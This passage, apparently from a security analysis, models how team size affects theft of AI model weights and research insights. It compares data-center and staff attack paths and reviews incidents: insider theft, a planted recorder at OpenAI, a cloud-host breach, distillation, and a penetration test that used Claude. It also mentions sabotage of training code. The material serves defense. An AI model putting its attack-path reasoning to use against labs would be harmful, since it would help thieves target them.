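An attacker with limited time may try only one path. If the attacker knows which path is easier, the chance of theft is the larger of f and t.

| f | Small team | Large team | Small team's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 15% | 13% |
| 10% | 10% | 15% | 67% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 100% |

The small lab now passes the halfway mark at 7.5 percent instead of 9.9. Once f reaches 15 percent, the small team has no advantage, because the attacker ignores the staff of both labs and goes through the data center. This is the only version of the model in which the objection fully succeeds.

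Suppose a theft costs $200,000 through the large lab's staff, $2 million through the small lab's staff, and $1 million through the data center that both labs use. The cheapest theft then costs $200,000 at the large lab, through its staff, and $1 million at the small lab, through the data center. The small team makes theft five times as expensive, rather than the ten times it would be if staff were the only way in.

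With these invented prices, having a small team protects a lab only from thieves who can spend more than $200,000 but less than $1 million. By RAND's rough limits, that range includes many criminal groups but not a leading state, whose standard operations can cost up to $10 million. If the data center route cost $100,000 instead, both labs would cost the same to rob.

Attackers rarely know in advance which path is easiest, and several may target the same lab. A state with a hundred people working on an attack can also try both paths at once. The two-path formula therefore seems better for states, while the easiest-path version seems better for a gang that can make only one serious attempt.

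### Criminals, lone insiders and states

The next table applies the two-path formula to different attackers. The values for criminals and states are invented. The values for insiders use Nevo's crude figure of 2 percent per person. The calculation counts ten researchers who can read the weights at the small lab, 20 at a large lab that has reduced access, and five outsiders at each lab's data center who could get around the encryption.

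| Attacker | f | t, small team | t, large team | Total, small team | Total, large team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals | 1% | 2% | 15% | 3% | 16% |
| A lone insider | 10% | 18% | 33% | 26% | 40% |
| A capable state | 40% | 20% | 60% | 52% | 76% |
| A capable state with a specialist at the site | 80% | 20% | 60% | 84% | 92% |

Against criminals, a low f is plausible. The experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems and former employees. These attacks succeed mostly because defenders make mistakes. Tampering with hardware is much harder for weak attackers, but the experts thought almost anyone could tamper with public software, which every lab's cluster depends on. The small lab's t could also be higher than its headcount suggests if nobody has time to check the settings.

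A lone insider can't pick the easiest way to attack, because their job determines where they start, such as at the racks for a technician or at a desk for a researcher. The small lab is still clearly safer against this threat, but its advantage would be much larger if the large lab hadn't cut access.

When the attacker is a state, the result depends mostly on f. Having a small team lowers the chance of theft by 24 percentage points if f is 40 percent, but by only 8 points if f is 80 percent. Today's accelerators don't reliably resist a specialist with long physical access, so a small lab shouldn't count on its size to protect its weights from a state that can place such a specialist at its data center.

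### Why team size matters more for ideas

Everything so far has been about weights. For algorithmic insights, t matters more, because a thief can learn an idea from a conversation without access to the chips.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's security levels for model weights to cover insights. At a workshop in May 2025, they asked 20 experts how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker and how well defenses could limit it. The resulting catalog has 44 attack techniques. Six are specific to insights, including drawing secrets out of someone in conversation, learning them from former employees and reading a screen over someone's shoulder. The experts considered spying on people, or using people to spy, the most serious threat.

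The framework has five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, matched to the same five classes of attacker as SL1 to SL5.

| Level | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | Software that watches important computers for break-ins |
| ISL2 | Sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it, and proper exit procedures for people who leave |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments with code names and lists of members, monitoring of staff behavior, and a ban on personal devices for research |
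| ISL4 | Separate encryption for each compartment, two people present for the most sensitive work, soundproof rooms and strict travel rules |
| ISL5 | No one working in more than one top compartment, no remote work on insights, and living quarters on site |

A compartment is a group of people allowed to know a particular set of secrets. Compartments are the framework's main defense, and large labs can use them to gain much of the small team's advantage.

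Suppose each employee has a 0.5 percent chance, an invented figure, of leaking everything they know. A thirty-person lab in which everyone knows everything then has a 14 percent chance of losing all its secrets. A lab of 3,000 that shares everything is almost certain to lose all of them. If the large lab divides its people and secrets into 60 compartments of 50 people, each compartment has a 22 percent chance of leaking, so the lab loses 22 percent of its secrets on average. The small lab's expected loss is still lower, at 14 percent, but any leak there exposes all its secrets.

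A small lab can't easily use the same defense. Splitting thirty people into five compartments would leave six in each, and someone would still have to combine their work into one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say that ISL5's ban on working across compartments is particularly difficult in AI research for this reason. Information also leaks between compartments at large labs, and some managers there have to know what is in several of them.

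The experts disagreed about whether the stricter measures are worthwhile. Those from intelligence work mostly considered soundproofing and shielded rooms essential for defending against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that these were necessary or worth the money. On measures that slow research down, some experts stressed the need for strong security and others stressed the serious drawbacks, but neither group generally disputed the other's point.

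Compute still matters for keeping insights secure, because training code runs on the cluster and finished weights can reveal some of the methods used to produce them. Protecting an insight therefore also requires protecting the model's weights. Some insights also show in a product's behavior, which anyone can study no matter how small the team that built it.

Weights and training methods also attract different thieves. Stolen weights work as soon as someone loads them onto suitable chips, but a stolen training method is useful only to someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it, so the likely buyers are rival companies and states. A small team can therefore be a real advantage even against a state when the state wants the lab's ideas rather than its weights, though less so if the state recruits a founder.

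How much a small team helps against sabotage depends on the kind of sabotage. Many people on the compute side can stop a run, for instance by cutting the power, and neither encryption nor a small research team prevents that. Secretly corrupting a model usually takes access to the training code or data, which researchers already have. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) recounts an allegation in the Chinese press that an intern sabotaged model training by changing the code. A small team has fewer interns but also fewer people to review their changes. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked a national strategy to deter states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems as the most important security priority.

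### What attackers have done so far

As of December 2025, no theft of a lab's model weights had been publicly confirmed, and none seems to have been confirmed since. The known incidents involve ideas, code and data, and most started on the lab side.

In March 2024, the US Justice Department charged a Google employee with copying AI trade secrets from the company's network to a personal account while secretly working with Chinese AI companies. Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI over trade secrets that a former xAI engineer had allegedly stolen. A judge dismissed the suit because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced the engineer to steal them, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). The ruling doesn't settle whether the engineer stole them.

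Code has proved easier to reach than weights. *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) reports that code from the French lab Mistral went on sale in September 2026. It closely resembled material that had leaked in May, and Mistral denied a second breach. *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that security researchers used Anthropic's Claude to get into one of OpenAI's code repositories that same month. They worked for the security firm Hacktron AI and were testing OpenAI's defenses, according to *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (International Business Times, 2026). Their test showed that outsiders could reach private code at one of the world's best-funded labs.

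The OpenAI recording case is the clearest alleged attempt to spy on a lab from inside. On September 30, 2026, OpenAI found an audio recorder wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a conference-room television. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) describes the evidence in the criminal complaint. Cameras elsewhere in the office had recorded an engineer, who had no permission to use the room, near it about six times in September. OpenAI then put a camera in the room that recorded the engineer checking behind the television. The engineer had also used a workplace tool to look up meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars.

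OpenAI fired the engineer and said it had no sign that the person had taken weights, source code or customer data. The complaint doesn't say what the recordings were for. Prosecutors argued that the engineer should stay in custody because of "considerable resources and ties to Saudi Arabia", and a judge agreed, according to Law360's *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*. None of this shows that a government was involved.

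If the allegation is true, the target was conversation among executives, which data center security would not have protected. At OpenAI, the engineer came under suspicion partly for being near an off-limits room. A thirty-person lab probably lets everyone into every meeting room, so the same behavior might not have looked suspicious there.

Spies also apply for jobs at labs. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, quotes a warning in Anthropic's stock-market filing that people have sought jobs at the company under false identities. A lab that hires five people a year can check each of them more carefully than a lab that hires a thousand.

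The best recent example on the compute side is the breach of Fireworks, a company that supplies AI systems and tools to more than 10,000 customers. In October 2026, criminals broke into a cloud provider that hosted its research machines. The next day they used the provider to reach Fireworks' development machines and run their own program there, according to *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026). They got datasets and other AI-related data as well as billing records. Fireworks isn't a frontier lab, and nobody has said that the thieves took frontier weights, but the case shows that ordinary criminals can reach an AI company through its host. A low f for criminals depends on a lab using the protections available to it.

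Neither f nor t covers distillation, a well-documented way to copy a model's abilities. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of using large-scale distillation to extract abilities from American models. Exposure to distillation depends on how many people can query a model, so a small lab with a popular product is still exposed, unlike one that sells nothing.

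### Why these cases can't settle f or t

A record with no known thefts of model weights is weak evidence of safety. If ten labs each had three models worth stealing, and the risk of theft were 9.5 percent per model, there would still be a one in twenty chance that none of the 30 was stolen. If half of all thefts stayed secret, the risk could be 19 percent per model with the same chance of no publicly known thefts.

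The record casts doubt on the highest invented figures. With a 15.9 percent risk per model, the chance of no thefts among 30 models is about one in 180. Nevo's 2 percent per person, applied to the hundreds of people who had access at some labs, would make a theft almost certain. Either these figures are too high or many thefts have gone unnoticed. But even a perfect record of preventing thefts would only put an upper limit on the total risk, and the answer for small teams depends on how that total divides between f and t.

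Counting incidents by path doesn't solve this, because incidents on some paths are easier to notice. A colleague may see a researcher behaving oddly, and a company may sue when an employee joins a rival. Someone who copies memory through a cloud provider's management software leaves the original file in place and may leave few traces, and the provider has little reason to announce the copying. The experts surveyed by Gekker and colleagues ranked better sharing of incident reports second in importance, so they evidently consider the present record inadequate.

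Most of the known targets are also large or well-known companies, so their cases can't show what t is for a lab of thirty people. Such a lab may have fewer known incidents because it is better protected, because fewer people have attacked it, or because nobody there is looking for intruders.

Even a complete record of past cases would be a poor guide, because attackers adapt. Thieves have little reason to study data centers while large labs let hundreds of people read their weights. If labs shrink their teams or restrict access, attackers will put more effort into the compute side. For a well-guarded small lab, f is therefore probably higher than today's incidents would suggest.
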